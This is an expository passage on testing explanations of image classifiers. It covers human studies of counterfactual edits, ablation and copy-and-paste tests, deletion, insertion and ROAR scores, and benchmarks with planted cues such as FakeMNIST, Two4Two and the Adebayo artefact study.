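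Unlike the choice experiments, the results for enhancement alone show that what people learned from the perturbations also helped them with natural images, because the test images were unaltered. The experiment resembles the retraining test of Ilyas and colleagues, with people in place of the new network, and it supports the claims about both prediction and recognition. The support is weaker than in the retraining test with shifted labels, because the practice images also showed the real moth with its correct name. The perturbation may have added information, drawn attention to a feature already there, such as the dot on one moth's wing, or removed distractions. In one animal photograph, it nearly erased some buffalo standing behind an antelope.

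Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies to the animal photographs, because the team raised a single logit for those, but not to the learning tasks, where the objective was the logit of the true class minus the average of the other logits.

Enhanced images might help students tell two classes apart and still give them a false idea of what one class looks like. With large perturbation budgets, the enhanced images of harmless moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This exaggerates a real difference from melanoma, which often has an irregular border, but it hides how varied harmless moles are.

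### Asking people which edit they prefer

Studies of visual counterfactuals more often ask people to rate the edits. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) compared their new method with DVCE, the earlier diffusion method that uses cone projection. The new method needs no robust classifier. It captions the photograph, replaces the original class name with the target's, and redraws the picture with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. It then adjusts the generator's inputs to make the classifier being explained more confident in the target class while keeping the background close to the original.

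The researchers drew 30 pairs of original and target classes at random from more than 3,000 edits between similar classes. They left out cases where either method's edit got less than 0.8 confidence in the target class. Thirty unpaid volunteers, who had not seen the edits before, each rated between 1 and 30 of the pairs. For each pair, they saw the original, four real images of the target class, and the two methods' edits, unlabeled and in random order.

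| Question | DVCE | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Is the edit realistic? | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Does it show meaningful features of the target class? | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Does it mainly change the class object? | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Which edit is better? | 18.1% | 59.5% |

(The other 22.5% of answers to the last question rated the edits as equal.)

The random order and hidden names are good safeguards, and the difference in realism is large. But participants already knew the target class, so the second question doesn't test whether they would have recognised it. In a forced-choice test, they could have answered that an edit looked more like a lighter than a volcano. Because of the 0.8 cut-off, the ratings also cover only cases where both methods had worked, and don't measure how often that happens.

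The third question favours edits that leave the background alone, and the new method's objective explicitly rewards such edits. If the classifier relies on the background, an accurate edit will change the background and so do worse on this question, as it would on the scores based on overlap with a marked box.

None of the four questions concerns the classifier, and much of what people rated may come from Stable Diffusion, which draws the target class from its name before the classifier is involved. Augustin and colleagues show cases where this first version looks poor or the classifier gives the target class almost no confidence, so the later adjustment matters. Having people rate the first versions too would be a useful control. If those did about as well on the second question, the ratings would mainly show that the generator can draw the class.

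### What people see and what the classifier uses

A forced-choice test with hard alternatives and a control perturbation can establish that people see the target class in an edit. When 60% of viewers pick the target out of nine animals, the claim that the edit looks like the target no longer depends on one researcher's interpretation. However, the classifier's decision may still rest on something else in the same edit.

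In the earlier example, an edit gives a dog whiskers and a slightly different texture. Participants see the same image whether the whiskers or the texture changed the classifier's answer, so they will choose "cat" equally often in either case. Their choices therefore can't show which one caused the change, however many people take part.

Some evidence suggests that people and robust classifiers also agree about natural images. Talbot and colleagues used their robust network's logit for the true class to predict which answers people would get right in the animal task. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the correct answer belongs to the image with the higher logit 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful because most of the images were not made to produce high logits in the network. But small or half-hidden animals are hard for both people and networks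 to recognize, so both can make mistakes on the same photographs while relying on different features of the animal.

If participants see nothing in a perturbation, that result is equally hard to interpret. Zhou and Firestone point out that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so participants can't see them whatever concepts they have. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, since changing an object's colour or pose also fools networks, and people see such changes but ignore them. Both points count against treating a null result as a refutation, because a perturbation may accurately show what the classifier has learned and still be invisible to people, or visible but meaningless to them.

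Dujmović and colleagues cite an extreme case from Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues, who added to each CIFAR-10 photograph a single pixel that indicated its class. Networks trained on these images learned to classify by that pixel and ignored everything else. An edit that perfectly reflected what such a network had learned would move only that pixel, and participants asked which animal the edit showed would have to guess.

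The result also depends on the viewers' expertise. After 128 practice images, people in the untreated group still classified only 38% of skin lesions correctly. If an edit had added the irregular border of a melanoma, they probably wouldn't have recognized it as a sign of the disease, though a dermatologist might have done so immediately.

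## Removing and transplanting the supposed feature

When an edit gives a cat a dog's snout and the classifier's answer changes, the snout may have had little to do with the change, even if every viewer agrees that it is there. An experimenter can find out by changing only the snout. An ablation test removes a supposed feature and measures how the classifier's output changes. A copy-and-paste test takes the feature from a natural image, puts it into another image, and measures the change in output there.

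### The procedure

1. Name the feature that the edit seems to add, ideally in a prediction written down beforehand.
2. Isolate it by drawing a boundary around the part of the perturbation that makes it up.
3. Remove it from the edited image by restoring the original pixels inside the boundary, and record the classifier's margin.
4. Add it alone to the original image by applying the perturbation only inside the boundary, and record the margin again.
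5. Compare both results with those of random changes that have the same area and size.
6. Repeat the test on natural images, removing the feature where it occurs and pasting it in where it doesn't.

Step 3 uses the image x + (1 − m)δ and step 4 uses x + mδ, where x is the original image, δ is the perturbation, and m is a mask that is 1 inside the boundary and 0 outside.

Suppose an edit adds a snout to a photograph of a cat on a carpet and also gives the carpet a faint grass texture that nobody notices. The classifier's margin of "dog" over "cat" rises from −3 to +2. The table shows three ways the two changes could have produced that result.

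| Image | Grass decides | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Snout alone | −2.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Grass alone | +1.5 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Snout and grass | +2 | +2 | +2 |

When the label depends mainly on the grass, the snout raises the margin by 0.5 and the grass by 4.5, for a total rise of 5. With the snout removed, the classifier still labels the edited image "dog", with a margin of +1.5. The viewers described the picture correctly, but the snout they named accounts for a tenth of the rise.

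When both the snout and the grass are needed to change the label, the snout alone raises the margin by 0.5 and the grass alone by 1, and having them together adds another 3.5. Removing either one turns the label back to "cat", so neither is sufficient by itself. The snout's contribution has no single value because it depends on the order in which the experimenter adds the two features. The snout raises the margin by 0.5 if it is added first, and by 4 if the grass is already there.

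The last column shows why the experimenter should both add and remove the feature. Adding the snout alone changes the label, but removing it from the edited image leaves the margin at +1.5. An experimenter who only removed it would conclude that the classifier ignores snouts.

A real edit has more than two parts, and ten parts would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to test. Comparing the named feature with the rest of the edit is usually enough. If the image is still classified as "dog" with only the rest of the edit applied, something other than the named feature is responsible, even if nobody has identified it as grass yet.

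The boundary can be difficult to draw because the grass texture may run across the snout. Cutting out the snout would then take some of the texture with it. An experimenter can check for this by blurring the perturbation inside the boundary, which keeps the broad shape of the snout and removes most of the fine texture. If the effect disappears, the visible shape probably didn't cause it.

### Random changes as a control

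Even the small rise of 0.5 may have nothing to do with snouts. Almost any change to a cat's face hides some of the features that made it look like a cat. Suppose 200 random changes with the same area and L2 length raise the margin by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about 9% of random changes would raise the margin by at least 0.5, so the snout's effect is not clearly larger than that of a random change.

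The random changes also need a similar shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of photographs of 200 bird species and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was 71% when they removed half of the area as scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed it as one randomly placed rectangle. When they removed 90% of the area, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a classifier can recover much of what a scattered mask hides, but it can't recover a bird's head if a rectangle covers all of it.

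A fair control for a snout is therefore a connected patch of about the same shape on the head, since a patch of carpet may matter less regardless of which features the classifier uses. The experimenter can also turn the snout perturbation upside down, as in the experiments with human participants. If the inverted snout raises the margin just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the shape that viewers recognised.

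### Sufficient and necessary sets of pixels

Kelly and colleagues, whose counterfactuals reuse pixel values from diseased images, give exact definitions of sufficiency and necessity for one image and one classifier. Both definitions use a mask that replaces pixels with a fixed value, typically zero.

- A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the label stays the same when the mask covers all the other pixels, and no smaller set within it has this property.
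- A set is a complete explanation if it keeps the label in the same way, the label changes when the mask covers the set itself, and no smaller set within it meets both conditions.

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" when pixel a is on, or when b and c are both on, and masking a pixel switches it off. In an image with all three on, {a} and {b, c} are each sufficient explanations. Neither is complete, because masking one leaves the other, which still produces "dog". The set {a, b} is complete because it produces "dog" by itself, and masking it leaves only c, which isn't enough. By the same reasoning, {a, c} is complete.

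An image can have several correct explanations, and showing only one can make the others seem unimportant. Kelly and colleagues use a tool that can look for more than one sufficient set of pixels, although they report that their medical images did not have multiple explanations. The tool covers up combinations of large blocks, splits the blocks that matter into smaller ones, and repeats this with different random divisions of the image. It then selects pixels greedily from the resulting ranking, so its sets only approximate the definitions.

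Under these definitions, pixels are sufficient if they produce the label on a masked background, whereas the snout test checks whether a snout is sufficient on a photograph of a cat. A snout surrounded by black may be labelled "dog" because nothing else in the image suggests a cat, but the same snout on a cat's face may not be. The definitions are also less useful for an image labelled "no tumour", as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. If a completely masked scan also gets that label, the empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation.

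### Masking, blurring and inpainting

Tests on an edited image show what the classifier is sensitive to. To learn whether it uses snouts to recognise dogs, the experimenter has to remove them from natural photographs of dogs. In an edited cat image, the experimenter could remove the snout by restoring the original pixels, but a natural dog photograph has no earlier version without the snout, so something else has to fill the space.

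Masking fills the region containing the supposed feature with black, grey or the average colour. This removes everything in the region, but it adds a flat patch with sharp edges that the classifier has probably never seen in training. Suppose a grey patch over the snout lowers the margin for "dog" by 2.0 on average, and an equal patch elsewhere on the head lowers it by 1.7. Most of the fall then comes from covering part of the head with grey, and only 0.3 is specific to the snout.

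Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but it may not remove the feature because it keeps the colours and rough layout. A blurred snout is still a dark, rounded area in the middle of a face, and blurred grass is still green. If blurring the grass has no effect, the classifier may not use grass, or it may use only its colour.

Inpainting fills the space with plausible content, often from an image generator. The result can look like a normal photograph, so the classifier is less likely to be reacting to a strange patch. But the generator may paint a new snout, since dogs in its training photographs have them, or it may paint a cat's nose and so add evidence for the other class. People can inspect the filled images and discard those that still show a snout, but they can't check for changes too faint to see.

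Atrey and colleagues use the causal-modelling term "fat-hand" for interventions that are meant to alter one thing but unintentionally alter others. In their game experiments, they could avoid masks by moving the bricks in the game itself and letting the program redraw the screen. This is seldom possible with photographs, although an experimenter can sometimes photograph the same dog on grass and on pavement. With existing photographs, the practical option is to fill the removed area in more than one way, with matched controls for each. If removing the snout has an effect only when grey patches are used, the patches are probably causing it.

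### Copy-and-paste tests

A snout cut from an edited image may contain faint adversarial patterns as well as the visible shape. Transplanting a feature from one natural image to another avoids this problem because neither image has been through an attack. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used such transplants to test whether their attacks worked because of their visible features or because of hidden patterns.

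Their attacks change the internal state of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. In the simplest version, the generator makes a square patch that covers one sixteenth of the photograph. The attack adjusts the generator's state to minimise

average of L(image with patch, target class) + penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and the average runs over photographs, patch positions, and distortions such as blurring and rotation. The patch therefore has to work on many photographs, and because it comes from a generator, it tends to contain things that people can describe. Casper and colleagues call these feature-level attacks.

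One of their patches, which contained coloured circles, made a standard ImageNet network label bees as flies. This suggested that a bee together with coloured balls might look like a fly to the network. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. Other patches suggested that adding something blue to a picture of an Indian elephant would make the network label it "African elephant", and they found pictures for which this worked.

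These predictions were more demanding than a description of the patch, because the traffic light had to work without being adjusted by an optimiser. They also concern a particular starting class. Casper and colleagues made images that raised the network's "fly" output as far as possible without starting from a bee. Those images contained little that resembled a traffic light, and the corresponding images for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian elephants. An attack that starts from real bees can find features that matter only when a bee is already present.

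The figures are harder to assess because the researchers selected them. For each of four attacks, they looked through the generated patches by eye for something that resembled a natural object, then tried up to ten natural pictures. (The limit did not apply to an attack that made the classifier label traffic lights as flies.) They tested the pasted object on 50 photographs and show the six on which the classifier's confidence in the target class rose most, with averages for those six. They do not say how many candidate pictures failed, or for how many of the 50 photographs the label changed.

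Choosing the best six of 50 results can greatly inflate the average. If a pasted object changed the target's confidence by random amounts averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best six would still show an average rise of about 16 points. Choosing the best of ten objects would increase this further. Selection alone is unlikely to produce a confidence of 97%, so the traffic light probably did have a strong effect on some bees, but the six best results don't show how common that effect is.

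Casper and colleagues report one useful control for their generated patches. When they pasted in ordinary pictures of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, the average confidence in the target was only 0.0024. So pasting in even a picture of the target doesn't usually produce the target label. But this control used random pairs of classes, and bees and flies are more alike than most pairs. The traffic light may have covered the part of the bee that distinguished it from a fly. A grey patch of the same shape in the same place would test for that, and a picture of another object would test whether the coloured lights mattered.

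They also printed the ten most effective of 100 generated patches and photographed each one beside nine household objects. The average confidence in the target class was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the effect survived printing and photography but varied greatly. The patches therefore don't depend on exact pixel values, but the effect could still come from other patterns in the printed patch rather than the visible feature.

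The result of the traffic light attack is doubtful for a different reason. Pasting a bee into a photograph of a traffic light made the network answer "fly". Casper and colleagues do not claim that this is necessarily an error caused by a strange association, since the picture now contains an insect.

Even a reliable traffic-light effect would show only that the network is sensitive to coloured discs in pictures of bees. Photographs of flies hardly ever contain traffic lights, but the discs may resemble something the network does use, such as a fly's large coloured eyes. An ablation could test this. If the hypothesis is right, covering the eyes in natural photographs of flies should lower the score for "fly" more than covering an equal area elsewhere.

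The size of the transplant also affects what the test can show. As a baseline for their own method, Kelly and colleagues copied every pixel of the explanation from the nearest diseased image onto the healthy one. When they allowed large differences from the original, this changed the label on photographs of skin more often than their method did. In the examples they show, however, the transplant replaced the whole mole. This shows that the new patch contains something sufficient to change the label, but the colour, the border or the texture could each be the reason.

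### Insertion and deletion scores

Testing named features takes a lot of human work, so researchers often use automatic versions that rank all the pixels. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko proposed two in *RISE* (2018). To compute the deletion score, researchers remove pixels from the image in order of their supposed importance and record the class probability as they go. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. For the insertion score, they start from an empty or blurred image and add the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

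Suppose an image has four equal parts, and the probability of "dog" starts at 0.9. Removing the grass first, then the snout, the ears and the sky, gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the area under the curve is about 0.23. Removing the snout before the grass gives 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, with an area of about 0.36. The ranking that puts grass first gets the better (lower) score, even though viewers would probably find the other ranking more sensible.

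Pixels can also be ranked by how much an adversarial perturbation changes them. Elliott and colleagues scored such rankings by deletion and insertion on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing deleted pixels with grey and starting insertion from a blurred photograph. Their attack with the added penalty had a deletion score of 0.07, better than any other method they compared, but its insertion score of 0.54 was among the worst. Blurring the map of changes, with the same classifier and perturbation, improved the insertion score to 0.63 but worsened the deletion score to 0.12.

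One of their baselines ranked pixels by how much they differed between the photograph and a blurred copy, without using a classifier. It scored 0.14 on deletion and 0.59 on insertion. The input gradient did worse on both, at 0.19 and 0.51, and so did an ordinary L2 attack after similar blurring, at 0.15 and 0.54. A method can therefore score well by finding where photographs contain detail, even if it reveals nothing about a particular classifier.

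*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains part of the disagreement between the scores. Sharp maps tend to score better on deletion, because removing a few well-chosen pixels can make the probability fall quickly, while more diffuse maps do better on insertion, because the classifier needs to see enough of the picture before it recognises anything. The paper favours deletion because its first steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion begins far from one. This advantage is limited to the early steps, since an image with 40% of its pixels replaced by grey isn't close to any photograph.

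Nielsen and colleagues compared six kinds of attribution map on CIFAR-10 and found that the best method on one score could be the worst on the other. For the standard network, integrated gradients ranked first on deletion and last on insertion, while Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap, did the reverse. Grad-CAM was also the only method to do better than a random map on insertion. They suspect that these results come from the replaced pixels, which the classifier never learned to interpret.

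### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.7% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs still held most of the information needed to label them, and the first network had failed because they were unlike anything in its training.

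Their solution is to retrain every time, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further sets with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from random weights on each damaged training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images with the same kind of damage. The more it falls, the better the map.

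The researchers tested 18 kinds of map on three datasets, with random rankings and a simple edge detector as controls. They made 540 damaged datasets, including versions that kept the important pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. All three had seemed to work when the classifier was not retrained. Squaring the gradient, which ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the output in either direction, made it slightly better than random. Two methods that combine squared or varying gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better. A small L2 perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to the gradient, so these results give little support to the idea that the pixels it changes most carry the most information about the class.

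Retraining a network after removing a feature produces a different classifier from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that accuracy may not fall if the removed information also exists elsewhere in the image. Suppose a classifier recognises cats only by their whiskers, and pointed ears always occur with whiskers. If the experimenter removes all the whiskers and retrains, the new classifier will use the ears and be just as accurate. This shows that whiskers aren't needed to identify cats in this dataset, even though the original classifier needed them.

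Retraining can hide a dependence even on something that carries no information about the label. Suppose the label is the sign of a number z, and three pixels have the values

x₁ = 0.2z + η, x₂ = 0.1z + η, x₃ = η,

where z and η are independent normal variables with the same spread, and η is the brightness of the light. A classifier that computes x₁ − x₃ gets 0.2z and is always right. Masking x₃ leaves 0.2z + η, and accuracy falls to about 56%. After retraining without x₃, a new classifier can compute x₁ − x₂, which is 0.1z, and be right every time. The first classifier depended heavily on x₃, but the retrained one shows no trace of it.

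Hooker and colleagues tested their procedure on artificial data with the same structure. Four of the sixteen inputs contained information about the label, and all sixteen contained a shared disturbance. When they removed the twelve uninformative inputs first, the original classifier's accuracy fell quickly, but a retrained classifier's accuracy did not. They took this as evidence against testing without retraining, because such a test seemed to give a good score to a completely wrong ranking. However, a least-squares classifier like theirs does give weight to the uninformative inputs, because they help cancel the disturbance. These inputs are suppressors, like the background pixel in the example by Haufe and colleagues. The drop in accuracy therefore correctly showed that the original classifier relied on them, and retraining removed this information.

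Of the four claims about an edited image, ROAR therefore tests the one about prediction, which is whether a pattern goes with the label in the data. Removing the pattern without retraining tests the classifier's sensitivity to it, but the result also includes the effect of unnatural images. Neither test alone shows which features a particular classifier uses.

Song and colleagues show that ROAR can give a map a better score after the map loses information about the classifier. In their example, the label is the first of two random bits, and a map correctly shows which bit a model relies on. If the model relies on the second bit, removing that bit leaves the first, so a retrained classifier can be fully accurate and the correct map gets the worst possible score. A processing step that makes every map point to the first bit produces the best possible score, although the map then contains no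 information about the model.

They then tested two simple kinds of blurring on maps for three image datasets. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. It improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later version of the benchmark that removes pixels differently, in 154 of 162. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought them level with two methods that had scored slightly better. The most likely reason is that a blurred map removes whole areas, as the random rectangle did, and a new classifier can't reconstruct these from their neighbours as it can scattered pixels.

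The shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If a map marks an entire dog, removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped grey patch, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. An accurate map could then score poorly because it is precise. An experimenter can check for this by training a classifier on the masks alone.

### Robust and standard classifiers

Viewers prefer the edits and heatmaps of robust classifiers, so it matters whether these also do better in removal tests. Nielsen and colleagues stopped using removal tests because their deletion and insertion results conflicted. Their alternative, EvalAttAI, adds faint copies of the heatmap to the image, as described earlier. It leaves no grey patches and doesn't change the classifier.

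Nielsen and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with random noise in place of a map as the control. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, consistently damaged accuracy more than random noise did. Robust networks had no reliable advantage, since training on noisy images helped some kinds of map and not others. On CIFAR-10, the standard network started with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 70% for the network trained on noisy images and 68% for the Bayesian one. They corrected for this by dividing each result by the result for random noise, but networks that differ so much in accuracy may differ in other relevant ways.

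Nourelahi and colleagues used deletion and insertion in a 2022 comparison that included adversarially trained networks. The networks and methods that did best on one score did worst on the other, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of network gives more faithful maps.

EvalAttAI also adds the whole map at once, so a map containing a snout and grass would score well even if only the grass affected the classifier's output. A more direct comparison would take edits from robust and standard classifiers, have people name the features they see, and apply only those features to the original images. In the example where the classifier responds mainly to grass, the named feature produces 0.5 points of the 5-point rise, or 10%. If that share were much higher for robust classifiers, with matched random changes as a control, their realistic edits would be better evidence of what they respond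 to.

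## Testing explanations on classifiers whose cue is known

Removing or transplanting a snout can show whether it matters, but only after somebody has thought of snouts. Nobody has a complete list of the features that an ordinary classifier uses, so nobody can work out how often a kind of explanation leads people to the right ones. Researchers can get round this by planting a cue, a pattern that they tie to the label themselves. The test then goes as follows:

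1. Tie a pattern to one label in the training images, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of one age group.
2. Train one classifier on these images and another on images without the tie.
3. Add the cue to new images and count how many labels change, to verify that the first classifier relies on the cue and the second doesn't.
4. Give explanations of both classifiers to a person or a program that doesn't know the cue.
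5. Count how often this reader names the cue for the first classifier (a find) and for the second (a false alarm).

Step 3 is a copy-and-paste test in which the experimenter already knows what to paste. Step 5 needs both counts, the reports of a tag when one was planted and the reports when none was. Suppose readers examine 100 classifiers with a planted tag and 100 without one. Using one method, they report a tag in 80 of the first group and 60 of the second, so 80 of their 140 reports, or 57%, are right. Using another, they report a tag in 50 and 5, so 91% of their reports are right. The first method finds more tags, but its reports are right only slightly more often than a guess would be. If only one classifier in ten relied on a tag, the share of correct reports would fall to 13% for the first method and 53% for the second.

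### Dots and digits in FakeMNIST

In *ECINN*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) made a very simple dataset of this kind, called FakeMNIST. They gave every MNIST digit a random new label and showed the label by whitening one of the top ten pixels in the left-hand column. For a label of 5, they whitened the sixth pixel. These ten pixels make up 1.3% of the image. The rest, including the digit, has nothing to do with the label, so a classifier can do better than guessing only by using the white pixel. An edit that turns a 3 into a perfect 8 is therefore a wrong explanation, however realistic it looks.

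Their own method uses an invertible network, which converts an image into a list of features and can convert any such list back into an image. It averages the features of the images that the network assigns to each class. Digits vary at random within a class, so averaging largely cancels them out, and the difference between two classes' averages consists mostly of the dot. The method edits an image by adding a multiple of this difference to its features and running the network backwards. The dot almost disappeared when just enough was added to put the image on the decision boundary, and it reappeared in the target's position when more was added. The digit stayed the same throughout.

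Hvilshøj and colleagues later used FakeMNIST to compare three counterfactual methods, using one classifier that relied on the dot and another that relied on the digit. The invertible network's edits changed its label every time and had no effect on the digit classifier. Plain gradient descent changed the label for 68% of images and the autoencoder-guided method for 84%, but both also altered the digits.

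The invertible network also ranked first on the usual automatic scores here, although several of those scores had been better for tiny, meaningless changes on ordinary digits. Its combined L1 and L2 distance was 6.8, compared with 11.6 for gradient descent and 47.4 for the guided method. The correct edit on FakeMNIST is very small, so a score that rewards small changes also rewards the correct edit, which is seldom true of photographs.

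The comparison is flawed because the invertible method explained an invertible network, while the other two explained an ordinary one. Using the digits could not have improved the ordinary network's predictions, but the network may still have responded to changes in them that never occur in handwriting. An edit that exploits such a response would correctly show that the network is sensitive to the change, but wrongly suggest that it uses the digits to classify unedited images. Replacing the digit in each test image with another natural digit, while keeping the dot, would show whether the network ignores digits in practice.

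### The Two4Two user study

FakeMNIST has a single cue, and programs rather than people read the explanations. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave people a harder problem in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* Their image generator, Two4Two, draws two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs can slide along the spine, and a number from 0 to 1 gives its position. A Peeky's legs point inwards, with values up to 0.52, and a Stretchy's point outwards, with values from 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so other cues can help a classifier tell them apart.

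The researchers planted two:

- Colour: where the leg positions overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The colours gradually even out away from the overlap, so colour helps just where the legs don't.
- Block shape: animals whose legs clearly identify them as Peekies have mostly cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies have mostly round ones. Near the overlap the shape is random, so it adds nothing to what the legs already show.

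Background colour and body posture had no connection with the label.

They then trained an invertible network that labelled 96.7% of test images correctly. To see what it had learned, they redrew images with one attribute changed at a time. Changing the block shape flipped the label for 3.9% of images, not much more than the 2.6% flipped by changing the background. But rounder blocks tended to push the output one way, while a new background pushed it either way at random. The researchers measured this difference with R², the share of the variation in the logit's change that a straight-line relationship with the attribute's change explains.

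The network's logit is wᵀz + b, where z is the image's list of features and w holds the weights. To make a counterfactual, the method replaces z with z + αw and inverts the network. This raises the logit by α times the squared length of w. For example, if w is (3, 4), an α of 0.2 changes the features by (0.6, 0.8) and raises the logit by 5. The method uses no separate generator, so any realism in the counterfactual comes from the network being explained.

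One group of participants saw rows of such edits, each row showing one animal changing from Peeky to Stretchy. A second group saw concepts, sets of images with highlighted regions that an algorithm had picked out from the network's activations. The third group saw a baseline, a grid of 50 unedited images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies. Making the grid requires only the network's outputs.

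The researchers first tested the grid alone to check that the cues weren't too easy. They recruited 50 people for this study and kept 43. Participants judged the legs correctly 86% of the time and colour only 49%. In the main study, 240 people watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 71 in the grid group, 62 in the counterfactual group and 59 in the concept group.

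| Attribute | Labels flipped by changing it | R² | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 0.93 | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 0.01 | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | about 3.5% | 0.00 | 70% | 71% | 32% |

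Overall, the counterfactual group was right 84.5% of the time and the grid group 80.8%, which was not a significant difference. Counterfactuals did help people find the legs and the colour, but they also led more people to blame the background. (The researchers had not planned the comparisons for single attributes in advance.)

On average, the grid group recognised relevant attributes 79% of the time and wrongly accepted irrelevant ones 17% of the time. The counterfactual group recognised 91% of relevant attributes but accepted 25% of irrelevant ones, so some of its advantage in finding cues came with a greater readiness to call any attribute relevant. The concept group accepted only 37% of relevant attributes and 75% of irrelevant ones, so its members would have done better by guessing.

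The background errors arose because the edits also changed the background slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each attribute in the edited images on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a full row of edits, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. In their written answers, 21 participants said they had noticed the background changing, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered, so even a very slight side effect of an edit can lead people to a false explanation.

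Some participants also expected a relevant cue to hold in every image. One argued that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in both colours. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour cue.

### Example images as a baseline

The counterfactual group in this study was right 84.5% of the time, where random answers would have been right half of the time. The grid group did nearly as well by looking at unedited images in order of the network's output. If the study had compared the counterfactuals only with no explanation, the invertible network would have received credit for everything that people can learn from seeing 50 animals and how the network classified them. A developer needs to know whether the explanation is better than the easiest reasonable alternative, and the grid takes almost no effort to make.

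Other studies have also found that example images help people at least as much as heatmaps or synthesised images do. In a large user study in 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen found that heatmaps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. According to Sixt and colleagues, Judy Borowski and colleagues found in 2020 that natural example images could help people understand a network's internal activations better than synthesised images.

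The grid, however, would show round blocks among the confident Stretchies even if the network ignored shape, because shape and leg position are correlated in the data. The 93% of participants who called shape relevant may have just been describing the images, which happened to give the right answer. Many would presumably have said the same about a grid for a network that ignored shape. Two4Two measures false alarms only on attributes unrelated to the label, which are easier to dismiss than a feature that always accompanies the real cue.

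### When the reader does not know the cue

Participants in the Two4Two study could work through a list of five attributes, but someone inspecting a real classifier has no such list. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how much explanations help without one. They used hand X-rays grouped by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they tied one class to a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

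To verify each network, they took images that lacked the artefact and that the network did not assign to the class tied to it, then added the artefact. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to that class, they counted it as relying on the artefact. They called a network normal if fewer than 10% of the images switched to the class being tested, whichever artefact and class they tried.

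They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps, made with four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- Concept scores, which measure how strongly a class's logit responds to a concept that the user defines by supplying example images.
- Training-image rankings, which list the training images that most influence the network's loss on a given image.

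They measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marked only the artefact. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for two unrelated natural images. The table shows the results for images with the tag.

| Dataset | Plain gradient, network relies on tag | Plain gradient, normal network | Guided backpropagation, network relies on tag | Guided backpropagation, normal network |
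|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal network than in the one that relies on the tag. A developer who concluded from a highlighted tag that the network was using it would be wrong in many cases.

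The blur was much harder to detect. For networks that relied on it, the maps' similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and datasets. When a heatmap marks the background, a viewer is more likely to think of the background's contents than of its sharpness.

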